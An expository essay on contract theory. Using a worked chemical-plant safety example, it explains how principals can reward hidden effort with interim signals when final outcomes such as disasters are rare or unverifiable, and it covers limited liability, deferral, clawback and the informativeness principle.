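# Using interim performance signals to reward effort when final outcomes are rare or unverifiable

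## The problem of paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists speak of moral hazard when one party pays another for work, the effort is a burden to the worker, and the payer cannot see how much effort went in. The usual remedy is to pay for results, but that works poorly when the result arrives years later, almost never appears, or cannot be established in court. Often both sides have evidence long before the result is in, such as a supervisor's view of the work or the outcome of a test. This evidence may be a much better guide to effort than the result, but neither side could prove it to a judge. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape incentives, offers several ways to make pay depend on it anyway.

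Suppose a company hires a team of four to keep a storage tank at its chemical plant from exploding. The team can check every valve and weld carefully, or it can walk around and only appear to inspect them. Careful work is tedious and sometimes leads to arguments with the production manager, and the tank probably won't explode either way. After a year without an explosion, the owner can't tell whether the team did the careful work she paid for.

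Some real jobs pose much the same problem. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a "head of preparedness" at $555,000 a year plus equity, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the job as anticipating potential harms from OpenAI's models and guiding how the company mitigates them. The salary is the same whether good work averted a catastrophe that year or there was none to avert, and the equity's worth depends on the company's value.

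### The parties and the order of events

The plant's owner is the principal, who wants the work done and pays the agent, here the team, to do it. "Effort" means anything that helps the principal but burdens the agent, including the quarrel with the production manager. Moral hazard differs from the problem of hiring the wrong people because the owner and the team know the same things when they sign the contract. The team gains its advantage afterwards, when it knows what it did and the owner does not.

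Events run in this order:

1. **Contract.** The owner offers terms, and the team accepts or declines.
2. **Hidden effort.** The team works carefully or it does not, and the owner cannot see which.
3. **Interim signal.** Some information about the effort comes to light.
4. **Final outcome.** The tank explodes, or the period that matters ends without an explosion.
5. **Payment.** The owner pays what the contract or her promise requires.

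In the textbook sequence, as *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) sets it out, the principal commits to a contract, the agent acts in secret, chance picks an outcome, and the principal pays. Adding a signal between the action and the outcome creates a period when the effort is over but the outcome is still undecided. The parties can then do things that would not have made sense earlier. They can replace the contract with a new one, a possibility that Edlin and Hermalin (2001) analyse in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*. The principal can also decide on a bonus or stop the project, and in some arrangements pays the agent during this period.

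If the team were rich and did not mind risk, the owner could rent it the whole venture for a fixed sum, as Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The team would then keep whatever the venture yields and bear every loss caused by its own carelessness, so it would choose the right level of care without any further incentive. But four inspectors cannot bear the loss of a chemical plant. Economists call this obstacle limited liability, meaning a limit on how little the team can be paid or how much it can lose. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) uses the common version, in which payments cannot be negative, so the worst the owner can do to a careless team is pay it nothing.

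A second obstacle is risk aversion, the preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average. The tank may explode even if the team works carefully, so pay that depends on whether it explodes depends partly on luck. A risk-averse team will want a higher average wage to accept that risk, and the owner bears the extra cost.

The floor makes it more expensive to motivate the team, even when nobody minds risk. Suppose the owner offers a bonus if the tank survives. A lazy team would probably collect it too, so the bonus must be large enough that the small improvement in the team's chances fully compensates it for the effort of taking care. A careful team's expected pay therefore exceeds the amount needed to compensate it for that effort, and the owner cannot recover the difference through fines. This difference is called the rent, and it can be very large for rare outcomes.

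### What the parties see and what a court can check

A piece of information is observable if both the principal and the agent see it. It is verifiable if one of them could prove it to a court or an arbitrator, so that a contract can depend on it. It is free to observe if nobody has to spend money to get it. People confuse these properties, partly because many everyday facts have all three.

In *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) describes a client who promises a barber $50 if the haircut is especially good and $10 otherwise. Both may know how good the haircut was, but no court could in practice enforce the agreement. Similarly, an employer may be able to tell that a worker is slacking but be unable to prove it. Rasmusen also distinguishes facts that a court cannot observe from terms that a court will not enforce, though the two usually have the same effect on incentives.

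The plant supplies an example of each combination that matters:

| Evidence | Do both sides see it? | Could a court check it? | Does it cost extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank explodes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A supervisor who works beside the team judges how careful it is, and the team knows her view | Yes | No | No |
| An independent engineer tests the welds and certifies the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
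| A consultant spends a month on site and gives both sides a frank opinion | Yes | No | Yes |
| The owner hears in confidence that the team cuts corners | No, only the owner | No | No |

The supervisor's judgement is the central case, and it differs from the confidential tip in who knows how well the team worked. When only the owner knows, she can save money by claiming that the team worked badly. *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information* (Bester and Münster, 2013) models this situation, and in the model a contract has to make a bad evaluation expensive for the owner who gives it. When both sides know, the owner can still refuse to pay, but she cannot mislead the team about the reason.

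The theory began with the easier case, in which signals can be written into a contract. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked when imperfect information about an agent's effort can improve on a contract that depends on the payoff alone. The article built on work by James Mirrlees and is the basis for much of the Nobel lecture. In Holmstrom's model, the parties can write any signal they both observe into the contract, so he does not distinguish observable signals from verifiable ones. He concedes in a footnote that employment contracts rarely mention the information that supervisors collect, and suggests that firms honour the unwritten understanding to protect their reputation in the labour market. Hermalin and Katz (1991) separated the two properties in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*. Their principal receives a signal that she cannot verify, and the parties may renegotiate,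 replacing the contract by mutual consent after the effort and before the final outcome.

An owner who lacks a good signal can buy one, which economists call monitoring. Holmstrom describes monitoring as the natural remedy for moral hazard but adds that complete monitoring is generally impossible or prohibitively expensive. He mentions that an owner can reduce the cost by investigating only after a bad result or by investigating at random.

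Random checks save less than they seem to under limited liability. As an illustration, suppose the team does not mind risk, the engineer's certificate reveals effort perfectly, and the owner sends the engineer without warning in one year out of ten. If she pays a wage every year except when the engineer catches the team slacking, that wage must be at least ten times the cost of the effort, because a team that slacks still gets paid nine times in ten. She could instead pay only in years when the engineer comes and finds careful work. A payment of ten times the cost of effort is then enough, and her average yearly bill falls to the cost of the effort, but the team works unpaid in nine years out of ten. Rarer inspections would make pay rarer still. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), which studies pay that depends on inspections as well as outcomes, rejects schemes that pay with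 only an arbitrarily small probability as trivial and of little practical use.

When the signal is free, the owner has a different problem, which is committing to pay based on it. The supervisor forms her impression during work she does anyway, so the owner already has the information and doesn't need to ration it.

### Two ways a final outcome fails

An explosion is easy to prove, but it is a poor basis for pay. Explosions are rare whether or not the team takes care, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the team was careful.

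Other outcomes would reveal effort well enough if someone could establish them. Bester and Münster mention the quality of a service whose value only the buyer knows, and the cash flow of a project inside a firm with several businesses, where it may be impossible to say which project earned the money. At the plant, a tank might fail after the team, a contractor and a valve maker have all worked on it, and it may be hard to tell whose work was to blame. Poor work on a weld might also show up as corrosion fifteen years later, when the result may be clear and easy to prove but the team has long since dispersed. In his lecture, Holmström favours making pay depend on information that arrives late, and he thinks longer vesting periods for executives would do little harm. That requires an agent who can wait for the money and an employer who will still be there to pay it, and some disasters would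 put the employer out of business.

Rare outcomes and unprovable outcomes need different remedies. If an outcome is rare but provable, the owner can still sign an enforceable contract on it, however expensive, and Hermalin and Katz's approach starts from such a contract. If she can prove neither the outcome nor anything else correlated with effort, she has no such contract to start from. In the extreme case that Rasmusen works through, the worker accepts any wage that is not negative and makes no effort, so the employer offers a wage of zero. Any remedy then has to come from outside the contract, through reputation, repeated dealings or the worker's conscience.

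### The running example

It helps to put numbers on the plant. Call this the running example. High effort costs the team an amount *c*, which includes the money value of the tedium, and low effort costs it nothing. The team does not mind risk unless stated otherwise, has no better offer elsewhere, and cannot receive less than zero. Halfway through the year the owner walks through the plant with the team and tries out its procedures, and the team either passes this interim test or fails it. Both sides see how the test went, it costs nothing extra, and no court could check the verdict. A court could easily establish whether there was a disaster. The probabilities are assumptions and describe no actual plant:

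| Event | Under high effort | Under low effort |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster during the year | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Team passes the interim test | 0.8 | 0.4 |

High effort halves the risk of disaster, from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. If we ignore any rent, high effort is worthwhile when a disaster would cost the owner more than 1,000 times *c*. That condition is easy to meet for a chemical plant.

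One in five careful teams fails the test, and two in five careless teams pass it. The likelihood ratio, *L*, lets us compare the test with the final outcome. It is the probability of the rewarded event under low effort divided by its probability under high effort, so a lower *L* means the event is better evidence of high effort. (Holmström's lecture uses the inverse ratio, so there a larger value is stronger evidence.) For a passed test, *L* is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. For a year without disaster, it is 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999, and an *L* of 1 would mean that the event carried no information about effort. An effort-sensitive signal is one that, like this test, separates high from low effort better than the final outcome does.

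Even over decades, the outcome reveals little about effort. Under the same assumed numbers, a team would have a 0.97 probability of avoiding a disaster for thirty years if it took care every year, and a 0.94 probability if it never did. A disaster would be evidence of low effort, since it is twice as likely after low effort as after high. But the owner can respond only by withholding pay, and she would have the chance to do so at most about twice in a thousand years.

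Suppose the owner begins the year thinking high and low effort equally likely. Twelve months without a disaster should raise her estimate of the chance of high effort from 50 per cent to only 50.025 per cent. A passed test should raise it to 67 per cent, and a failed one should lower it to 25 per cent. An owner in the model doesn't need these estimates, because she wrote the contract and can work out what the team will do under it. Holmström calls it "quite surprising" that the best contract still sets pay as if the owner were inferring effort from the evidence. The stronger the evidence, the further pay departs from a flat wage.

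## Why paying on a rare outcome is expensive

The owner of the chemical plant could ignore the interim test and promise the team a bonus if the year passes without a disaster. A court can enforce that promise, but the bonus would have to be large.

### The cheapest bonus

Let *p* be the probability of the rewarded event when the team works carefully, and *q* the probability when it doesn't. If the owner offers a bonus *b*, a careful team can expect *pb* − *c* and a careless team *qb*. The team will take care only if *pb* − *c* is at least as large as *qb*, so the smallest bonus that works is

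*b* = *c* / (*p* − *q*).

The owner has no reason to add a fixed wage, because the team has no better offer elsewhere and would collect the wage whether or not it checked the valves. Paying the team after a disaster would be even worse, because careless teams have more disasters and the bonus would have to rise to offset this payment.

The owner pays the bonus with probability *p*, so her average bill is *pc* / (*p* − *q*). Dividing the top and bottom by *p* gives

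expected pay = *c* / (1 − *L*),

where *L* is the likelihood ratio *q*/*p*. As *L* approaches 1, the bill grows without limit.

In the running example, care raises the probability of a year without disaster by only 0.001, so the bonus must be 1,000*c*. A careful team collects it in 999 years out of 1,000, so its expected pay is 999*c*. Of this, *c* compensates the team for the work and 998*c* is rent. A careless team would also earn 998*c* on average from the same bonus. If the team regards a year of careful work as a $20,000 burden, she must promise $20 million a year and will nearly always have to pay it.

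A rent this large can change whether the owner wants careful work at all. Without the rent, careful work is worth paying for if a disaster would cost her more than 1,000*c*. When she has to pay 999*c* to cut the risk by one in a thousand, a disaster must cost more than 999,000*c* before the bonus is worth offering. If the cost of a disaster falls between these two figures, careful work is worth more than it costs the team, but a sensible owner still won't pay for it.

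### Rare disasters and rare breakthroughs

Rarity alone doesn't explain the 999*c*. A research team might make a breakthrough in a given year with probability 0.002 if it works hard and 0.001 if it doesn't. The difference is again 0.001, so the bonus is again 1,000*c*. But the employer pays a hard-working team the bonus only about once in 500 years, so the team's expected pay is 2*c*. Hard work doubles the chance of a breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5, the same as for a passed interim test.

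The difference in expected pay between the two cases grows as the events become rarer. If careful work cuts the yearly risk of disaster from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand, expected pay rises to 9,999*c* because the employer pays the bonus nearly every year. If hard work raises the chance of a breakthrough from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, the bonus rises to 10,000*c*, but expected pay stays at 2*c* because the employer rarely pays it.

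Risk aversion is a serious obstacle to paying for breakthroughs. Suppose the researchers start with nothing and their satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay, so a hundred times the money makes them only ten times as satisfied. Let *c* now be the certain wage that would just compensate them for the effort. The bonus then has to be a million times *c*, and the employer's average bill is 2,000*c* instead of 2*c*. A cap on pay can also rule out the scheme. If the largest bonus the employer can afford, or the law allows, is 500*c*, hard work raises the researchers' expected pay by only half of what would compensate them for the effort, so they won't work hard.

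Punishing the disaster would be far cheaper than rewarding its absence, but the team can't pay a large enough fine. Suppose the owner pays the inspection team a fixed wage of 2*c* and fines it 1,000*c* if the tank explodes. A careful team expects to pay *c* in fines and a careless team 2*c*, so being careful saves the team *c*, exactly what the effort costs. The wage covers the effort and the expected fine, so the team earns no rent and the owner pays *c* on average after fines.

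| Scheme | Probability it applies with high effort | Probability it applies with low effort | Bonus or fine | Owner's average cost | Team's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus after a year without disaster | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,000*c* | 999*c* | 998*c* |
| Bonus after a breakthrough | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1,000*c* | 2*c* | *c* |
| Fine after a disaster, with a fixed wage of 2*c* | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1,000*c* | *c* | 0 |

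Whether the team takes care depends on the gap between what it ends up with if there is a disaster and what it ends up with if there isn't. That gap must be 1,000*c*, and it can come from the owner's bonus, the team's own money, or both. If the team had savings of 100*c* and could pledge them, the owner would need to offer a bonus of only 900*c*, and the rent would fall by 100*c*. Each further dollar the team can put at risk reduces the rent by a dollar, until the rent is zero.

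### The judgment-proof problem

Companies face the same limit when they harm outsiders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls anyone who cannot pay in full the damages he legally owes "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way.

In Shavell's model, the right level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, where the injurer owes damages whenever he causes an accident, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets can't cover the harm instead minimises the cost of care plus his expected loss of those assets. An injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. An injurer who can't cover the harm may also take up activities he should avoid. Shavell's example is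 an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is worst for the largest harms because the penalty cannot exceed the injurer's assets. A utility with $100 million in assets would bear a tenth of a $1 billion loss and a hundredth of a $10 billion loss. It therefore has no more reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one, even though the larger one justifies much more care.

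A negligence rule gives the injurer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. He owes damages only if his care fell short of a legal standard, so he can escape liability completely by meeting it, whereas under strict liability more care only makes him less likely to have to pay. Shavell finds that this stronger incentive can produce the right level of care even when the injurer's assets fall somewhat short of the harm. But the court has to establish how much care he took, which it can't do at the chemical plant.

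Insurance has a similar weakness. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. In the model, a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no insurance, and a risk-averse one buys none if his assets are low enough. The law can make full cover compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful he is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, he takes no care, because an accident no longer costs him anything.

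Shavell also considers excluding anyone who lacks enough assets, but objects that this is a blunt remedy. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage while its expected damage is only about $100,000, so requiring $2 million in assets would shut out operators who could easily pay for the expected damage. He also suggests direct safety regulation, liability for parent companies and criminal penalties, but finds drawbacks in most of these. Regulation, for instance, depends on the regulator's ability to write suitable rules.

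### Keeping the same money at risk for many years

Under a one-year contract, one year of care costs 999*c*. An owner who can commit for longer gets much more for her money, because a team waiting for a large payment has a reason to be careful in every year it waits.

The owner could promise the team a single bonus after thirty years without a disaster, and nothing if there is one. Ignoring interest, a bonus of about 1,059*c* keeps the team careful throughout in the running example. The rent is still 998*c*, but it now pays for thirty years of care, and the owner's expected payment is about 34*c* per year. However, the team has to work for thirty years before it receives any money.

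Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, work out the best long-term contract for a manager who is less patient than the principal. They begin with the explosion at BP's Texas refinery in March 2005, after which an independent panel criticised the company's leadership on process safety. In their model, the manager runs a business that earns steady profits but occasionally suffers a large loss, which the principal bears. Her hidden effort makes losses less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. She starts with no money and can't receive negative pay. The contract can change her pay and the size of the business depending on past losses.

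The manager's stake is the present value of everything she still expects to get from the contract. She stays careful only if each loss reduces her stake by at least her benefit from slacking divided by the increase in the rate of losses that slacking causes. This minimum penalty is the same ratio as *c* / (*p* − *q*), so in the running example it would be 1,000*c*. It has to grow with the business, because a manager of two plants saves herself twice as much trouble by neglecting both. The best contract imposes exactly this penalty, since a harsher one would use up the stake faster without making her any more careful than the model requires.

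As soon as there is a loss, the manager's pay stops and she goes on probation. Her stake then grows as long as no further loss occurs. Once it is large enough, the business invests and expands at its maximum rate. She starts to receive a steady flow of pay only when her stake reaches a higher threshold, and the pay continues until the next loss. Investment comes before pay because both sides gain from growth, and because growth lowers the cost of deferring her pay. Unless investment is very cheap, though, it also has to wait for a good record, because she has more to gain from neglecting a bigger business.

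The contract shrinks the business only when the manager's remaining stake can't cover the penalty for another loss. Suppose her stake is one and a half times the penalty when a loss occurs. Afterwards her stake is only half the penalty, and because her pay can't go below zero, a second loss could cost her only half of what it should. So the contract cuts the business in half, which halves the penalty, and her remaining stake is just enough to keep her careful. If her stake had been at least twice the penalty, the business could have stayed at its full size.

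A few losses close together can therefore shrink a business a great deal. Biais and colleagues find that if the business's maximum growth rate is low, it eventually shrinks to nothing. If investment is cheap and losses are rare enough relative to that rate, the business grows without limit, though more slowly than it would if the principal could observe effort.

The manager in this contract always takes care, so every loss is bad luck. Both parties know this, yet the contract still requires the principal to shrink a profitable business. Biais and colleagues assume that both parties can fully commit to the contract, so they cannot later agree to leave the business at its full size. To enforce the contract, a court must also be able to establish when the losses happened, but it does not need to know anything about the manager's effort. The model has no interim signal.

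I would be more cautious about applying the theory to the very largest disasters, because it only works if the principal can cover the loss and the business survives and can be shrunk.

### Waiting for more evidence

Sometimes the consequences of an agent's single effort emerge over many years. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) studies how long the principal should wait before paying for that effort. Its examples include credit ratings, which people can judge better as a loan matures, and a bank's risk management, which faces a real test only in a crisis.

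They measure the evidence as 1 − *L*, where *L* is the likelihood ratio. This is zero if low effort would have been equally likely to produce the record so far, and one if low effort could never have produced it. For each possible payment date, they look for the record that would be the best evidence of high effort, which at the plant is no disaster up to that date. When the agent doesn't mind risk, the cheapest contract pays only for such a record, and the present value of his expected pay is again *c* / (1 − *L*).

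Waiting can't make the best available evidence worse, because the principal can always disregard later news. But waiting costs money because the agent is less patient than the principal and wants a larger payment in return for the delay. If the agent would otherwise earn a rent, the principal should wait only until the percentage by which the evidence improves each year falls to the percentage that a year's delay adds to the cost.

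We can apply this rule to a variant of the running example. Suppose the team does a single welding job, and careful work lowers the tank's yearly disaster risk from about two in a thousand to about one in a thousand for as long as the tank stands. After one year without a disaster, 1 − *L* is about 0.001. After twenty years it is about 0.02, which is twenty times as large but still weak evidence. If the team's annual discount rate is five percentage points higher than the owner's, she should pay after about twenty years under this rule. The present value of her expected payment is then about 137*c*, compared with about 1,050*c* if she pays after one year. If the gap is only one percentage point, she should wait about 95 years, which is longer than the welders will live.

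If the agent could earn a good living elsewhere, the principal has to offer him a valuable package anyway, so she can't save money by collecting better evidence to reduce his rent. She then delays pay only as long as she must to motivate him, and may split it between an early date and a late one. A risk-averse agent needs payments spread over more dates and a wider range of records, and a cap on pay has much the same effect. In both cases, the agent needs a better record to earn the same payment later.

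Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp assume that every signal is verifiable and that the principal can commit to the contract. They count annual performance reviews among the possible signals, so in their model the contract can base pay on an early, informative review just as it can on an explosion. The owner's interim test is unverifiable, so the parties cannot write it into such a contract.

### When regulators require deferral and clawback

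After the financial crisis, regulators in many countries required banks to hold back bonuses for years and to make them subject to clawback, which lets an employer cancel or recover pay when bad results come to light. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) describes UK rules that deferred the variable pay of important risk-takers for three to seven years and exposed it to clawback for seven to ten. In the paper's model, such rules can make bankers less careful.

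Shareholders write the manager's contract, and they want less care than society does because they expect the government to rescue the bank if it fails. A minimum deferral period raises the cost of every contract that would otherwise have paid sooner, so shareholders reconsider how much care to pay for. If the manager has good offers elsewhere, the value of her package is roughly fixed, and shareholders who want more care have to pay her later, when there is better evidence of how careful she was. A slightly longer minimum deferral period then raises the cost of low care relative to high care, so shareholders choose more care.

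If she has no such offers, they can also get more care by raising the bonus. The effect of the rule then depends on how quickly evidence accumulates at different levels of effort. The plant's inspection team is in this position because it has no better offer and earns a large rent. Very long deferral periods reduce care in either case, because more care requires a larger bonus, which costs more to defer.

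Clawing back bonuses adds nothing to deferral in this model. If shareholders have to wait four years before paying a bonus, they will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long. Clawback can help when the manager has good outside offers, but only if it also covers her base pay, because shareholders would otherwise turn part of the bonus into salary.

*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) points out that clawback works like deferral as long as the agent can't spend the money until the employer's right to recover it has expired. If he has already spent it, clawback amounts to a fine that he may be unable to pay.

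## How an effort-sensitive signal lowers the cost

We assume for now that a court can check whether the team passed the interim test, so the owner can write the test into the contract. Under this assumption, we can work out the most that the signal could save her.

A careful team passes the test with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.4. The smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile for the team is *c*, the burden of a year of careful work, divided by the difference between these probabilities, or 2.5*c*. A careful team collects it four years in five, so its expected pay is 2*c*, compared with 999*c* when the owner pays for a year without disaster. If *c* is $20,000, the owner promises a bonus of $50,000 instead of $20 million. A signal that revealed effort perfectly would lower expected pay to *c*, so this rough test achieves 997*c* of the possible 998*c* saving.

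Careful work also becomes worth paying for at many more plants. The owner pays 2*c* to cut the risk of disaster by one in a thousand, so the bonus is worth paying if a disaster would cost her more than 2,000*c*. Without the test, the threshold was 999,000*c*.

### Pay as a statistical test

A researcher who wanted to show that careful and careless teams differ would need about 20 teams in each group if she compared their results on the interim test, but about 23,500 in each group if she compared a year's disasters. These figures come from the usual normal approximation, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

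Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, relate pay to statistical testing for an agent who runs a machine or a power grid. The agent chooses between a low-effort and a high-effort way of controlling the system, and the principal sees only noisy readings. She can pay one of two amounts. The best rule is a likelihood ratio test, in which she pays the higher amount when the readings are sufficiently more probable under high effort than under low effort. If fines are impossible, the lower amount is zero. Leaving aside an adjustment for delay, the higher amount must be worth as much to the agent as the extra cost of effort divided by the difference between the test's power (the chance that a hard-working agent gets the higher amount) and its false-positive rate (the chance that a lazy one does). At the plant these are 0.8 and 0.4, which again gives 2.5*c*.

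A false-positive rate of 40% is good enough here, though it would be far too high in a scientific study. The owner only needs slacking to cost the team enough in lost bonuses that they prefer to work, and she can do this without discovering what the team did.

However, the sample size a researcher needs is an unreliable guide to what the owner pays. The research team's rare breakthrough would also require about 23,500 observations per group, yet rewarding it costs only 2*c* on average. Whether the rare event is good or bad news about effort changes the owner's cost without changing the sample size.

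### The ratio and the difference

Suppose a careful team finds a hairline crack in one year out of ten, and a careless team never does because finding one requires checking every weld. The difference in probability is 0.1, a quarter of the difference for the interim test, so the bonus for finding a crack has to be 10*c*. But the careful team's expected pay is just *c*, so it earns no rent.

The difference between the two probabilities determines the size of the bonus, while the likelihood ratio determines the average payment. The rent equals what a careless team would collect on average from the same bonus. With the interim test, that is 0.4 times 2.5*c*, or *c*. With the crack, it is zero because careless teams never collect the bonus.

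This ranking depends on the team not minding risk. Suppose instead that the team's satisfaction rises with the square root of its pay, as it does for the risk-averse researchers, and that *c* is again measured as a guaranteed wage. The bonus for the interim test then rises to 6.25*c* and the owner's average cost to 5*c*. The bonus for finding a crack rises to 100*c* and the average cost to 10*c*, so rewarding the interim test costs half as much. If pay were capped at 5*c* a year, even a risk-neutral team would work only for the interim bonus.

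### Combining signals

The owner could also run three interim tests and pay only if the team passes them all. If the results are independent given the team's effort, a careful team passes all three with probability 0.512 and a careless one with probability 0.064. The likelihood ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and expected pay falls to about 1.14*c*.

This saving depends on the tests being independent. If the same supervisor marks all three and repeats her first impression, the second and third add no information and expected pay stays at 2*c*. More tests also make the bonus harder to earn. With ten independent tests, expected pay is about 1.001*c*, but the team must pass all ten to receive a bonus of about 9.3*c*, which a careful team does only about one year in nine. For the risk-averse team, average pay would be about 9.3*c*, more than with a single test.

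The owner can also use the final outcome as a signal by paying the bonus only if the team passes the interim test and no disaster follows. If the test result and the final outcome are independent given effort, this lowers expected pay from 2.000*c* to 1.998*c*. The bonus stays at 2.5*c*, so the whole saving comes from the rare years in which a careful team passes the test and the tank explodes anyway.

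| Rewarded event | Probability under high effort | Probability under low effort | Likelihood ratio | Expected pay, risk-neutral team | Expected pay, risk-averse team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 999*c* | 999,000*c* |
| Interim test passed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2*c* | 5*c* |
| Crack found | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | *c* | 10*c* |
| Three independent tests passed | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 1.14*c* | 2.55*c* |
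| Interim test passed and no disaster | 0.7992 | 0.3992 | 0.4995 | 1.998*c* | 4.995*c* |

The saving of 0.002*c* may not be worth the wait, because the owner would have to hold back the bonus for another six months to see whether the tank survives. If the team's annual discount rate is five percentage points higher than hers, the delay costs her about 0.05*c*, 25 times what she saves. Making the bonus depend on the outcome would be more valuable if the team could learn to pass the test without making the tank safer.

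### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom gives a general condition for an extra signal to be worth using. Let *x* be the final outcome, *y* the signal and *a* the agent's effort, and let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the probability of seeing that outcome and that signal together. The signal is uninformative if this probability splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

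so that the signal appears only in a factor that does not depend on effort. Statisticians would then call the outcome a sufficient statistic, meaning that anyone who knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from the signal. The informativeness principle states that a contract using both the outcome and the signal can make both parties strictly better off than the best contract on the outcome alone if, and only if, the probability does not split in this way.

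The interim test is informative in this sense because, among years without a disaster, a pass is about half as likely under low effort as under high effort, while a fail is about three times as likely. A newspaper report that the tank exploded is uninformative, because the owner already knows about the explosion and the journalist knows nothing about the welds.

A signal can also be useful because it changes what an employer can infer about effort from the outcome. Holmstrom describes a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because a component outside his control fails. If the owner knows which component failed, she can pay the repairman more when the failure wasn't his responsibility, which makes a given level of effort cheaper to motivate.

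The theorem applies to a risk-averse agent whose best choice of effort under the outcome-only contract is unique and lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible levels. The signal must cost nothing to collect or use, and the parties must be free to write any contract they like. Under those conditions, even a very noisy signal has some value, because the contract can make pay depend on it only slightly. For a small enough change in pay, the improvement in incentives is roughly proportional to the change, while the loss from the extra risk to the agent is roughly proportional to the square of the change. In most cases, the owner can get some improvement by simply dividing the signal into good and bad results.

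The plant's team does not satisfy these conditions because it is risk-neutral and can't be paid less than zero. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative signal can be worthless in this case. The cheapest contract pays only for the results that most strongly indicate high effort, so a signal helps only if it adds information about effort when those results occur. In one example, a signal distinguishes better from worse effort when output is low but reveals nothing when output is high. The signal doesn't help because the agent already gets nothing for low output, so the principal can't cut the agent's pay further.

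An inquiry after an explosion would have the same problem, because the team has already lost its bonus and evidence of carelessness couldn't reduce its pay further. The inquiry could help only if it cleared careful teams so reliably that the owner preferred to pay them the bonus despite the explosion. Investigating only after bad results can save money when the owner is able to cut pay further, which isn't possible here. The interim test is useful because it provides evidence in years without a disaster, when an outcome-only contract would pay the bonus.

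The original theorem also relies on the first-order approach, which assumes that an agent with no reason to reduce his effort slightly has no reason to choose any other level of effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) drops this assumption. It describes a manager who can run a sensible project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a fanciful project that interests him. Counting his hours in the office helps to detect shirking, but it doesn't help if his real temptation is the fanciful project, because he would work long hours on that too. A signal should therefore help to distinguish the desired action from every alternative. Even then, it can fail to add value when several temptations are equally strong, though only for exceptional parameter values.

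### What to do with a good signal

The principle establishes that a signal has value, but not how much value it has or how pay should respond to it. In the running example the answer is simple because the team either gets the bonus or doesn't, but most managers have more complicated contracts.

*How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), considers a manager who gets nothing if output (the share price, for example) falls below a threshold, and more the further output rises above it. A signal of hard work may not justify lowering the threshold, because it can also change how much credit the manager deserves for a given level of output. For example, a firm may have few competitors because the manager's good products drove them away, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But high profits are also easier to earn with few competitors, which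 is a reason to raise it, and this second effect may be stronger.

A signal may also reveal how precisely output measures effort. When the measure is more precise, a high threshold should fall because even fairly good output becomes convincing evidence of effort, and a low threshold should rise because even fairly poor output becomes convincing evidence of slacking.

Chaigneau and colleagues study how steeply pay should rise above the threshold in a special case where the best contract is a grant of share options. The threshold is then the strike price, the price at which the manager can buy shares, and the slope is the number of options. They find that a signal should change the number of options only if it reveals how precise output is. Other good or bad news about performance should change the strike price. Companies usually keep the strike price fixed and let performance determine how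 many options the manager receives. I wouldn't treat this finding as practical advice on its own, because the special case assumes logarithmic utility and normally distributed output, but it does show that a company has to decide how to use a signal as well as which signal to choose.

### When one measure is cheaper for every agent

Which measure was cheaper, the crack or the interim test, depended on whether the team was risk-averse. An owner who doesn't know her team's attitude to risk would like a measure that is cheaper whatever that attitude is. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, works out when such a measure exists.

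Xia's main example has a firm that wants a worker to make a full effort, at a cost to him of 1, which would guarantee a good outcome. The firm can't see the outcome. It has a choice of three measures:

- One always gives a verdict, and is right 70% of the time.
- A more selective measure gives no verdict half the time, and is right 80% of the time when it does.
- A graded measure always gives a verdict and labels it strong or weak. Strong verdicts are right 80% of the time and weak ones 60%, and the two are equally common.

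If the worker is risk-neutral and can't receive negative pay, the firm pays 3.5 on average with the measure that is right 70% of the time and about 2.67 with the selective one. The selective measure is cheaper because its good verdicts are stronger evidence of effort. If the worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, the costs become 17.5 and about 17.8, so the selective measure is now slightly more expensive. The graded measure costs about 15.5 in that case, because the firm can pay a small bonus for a weak good verdict instead of paying a bonus only for a strong one.

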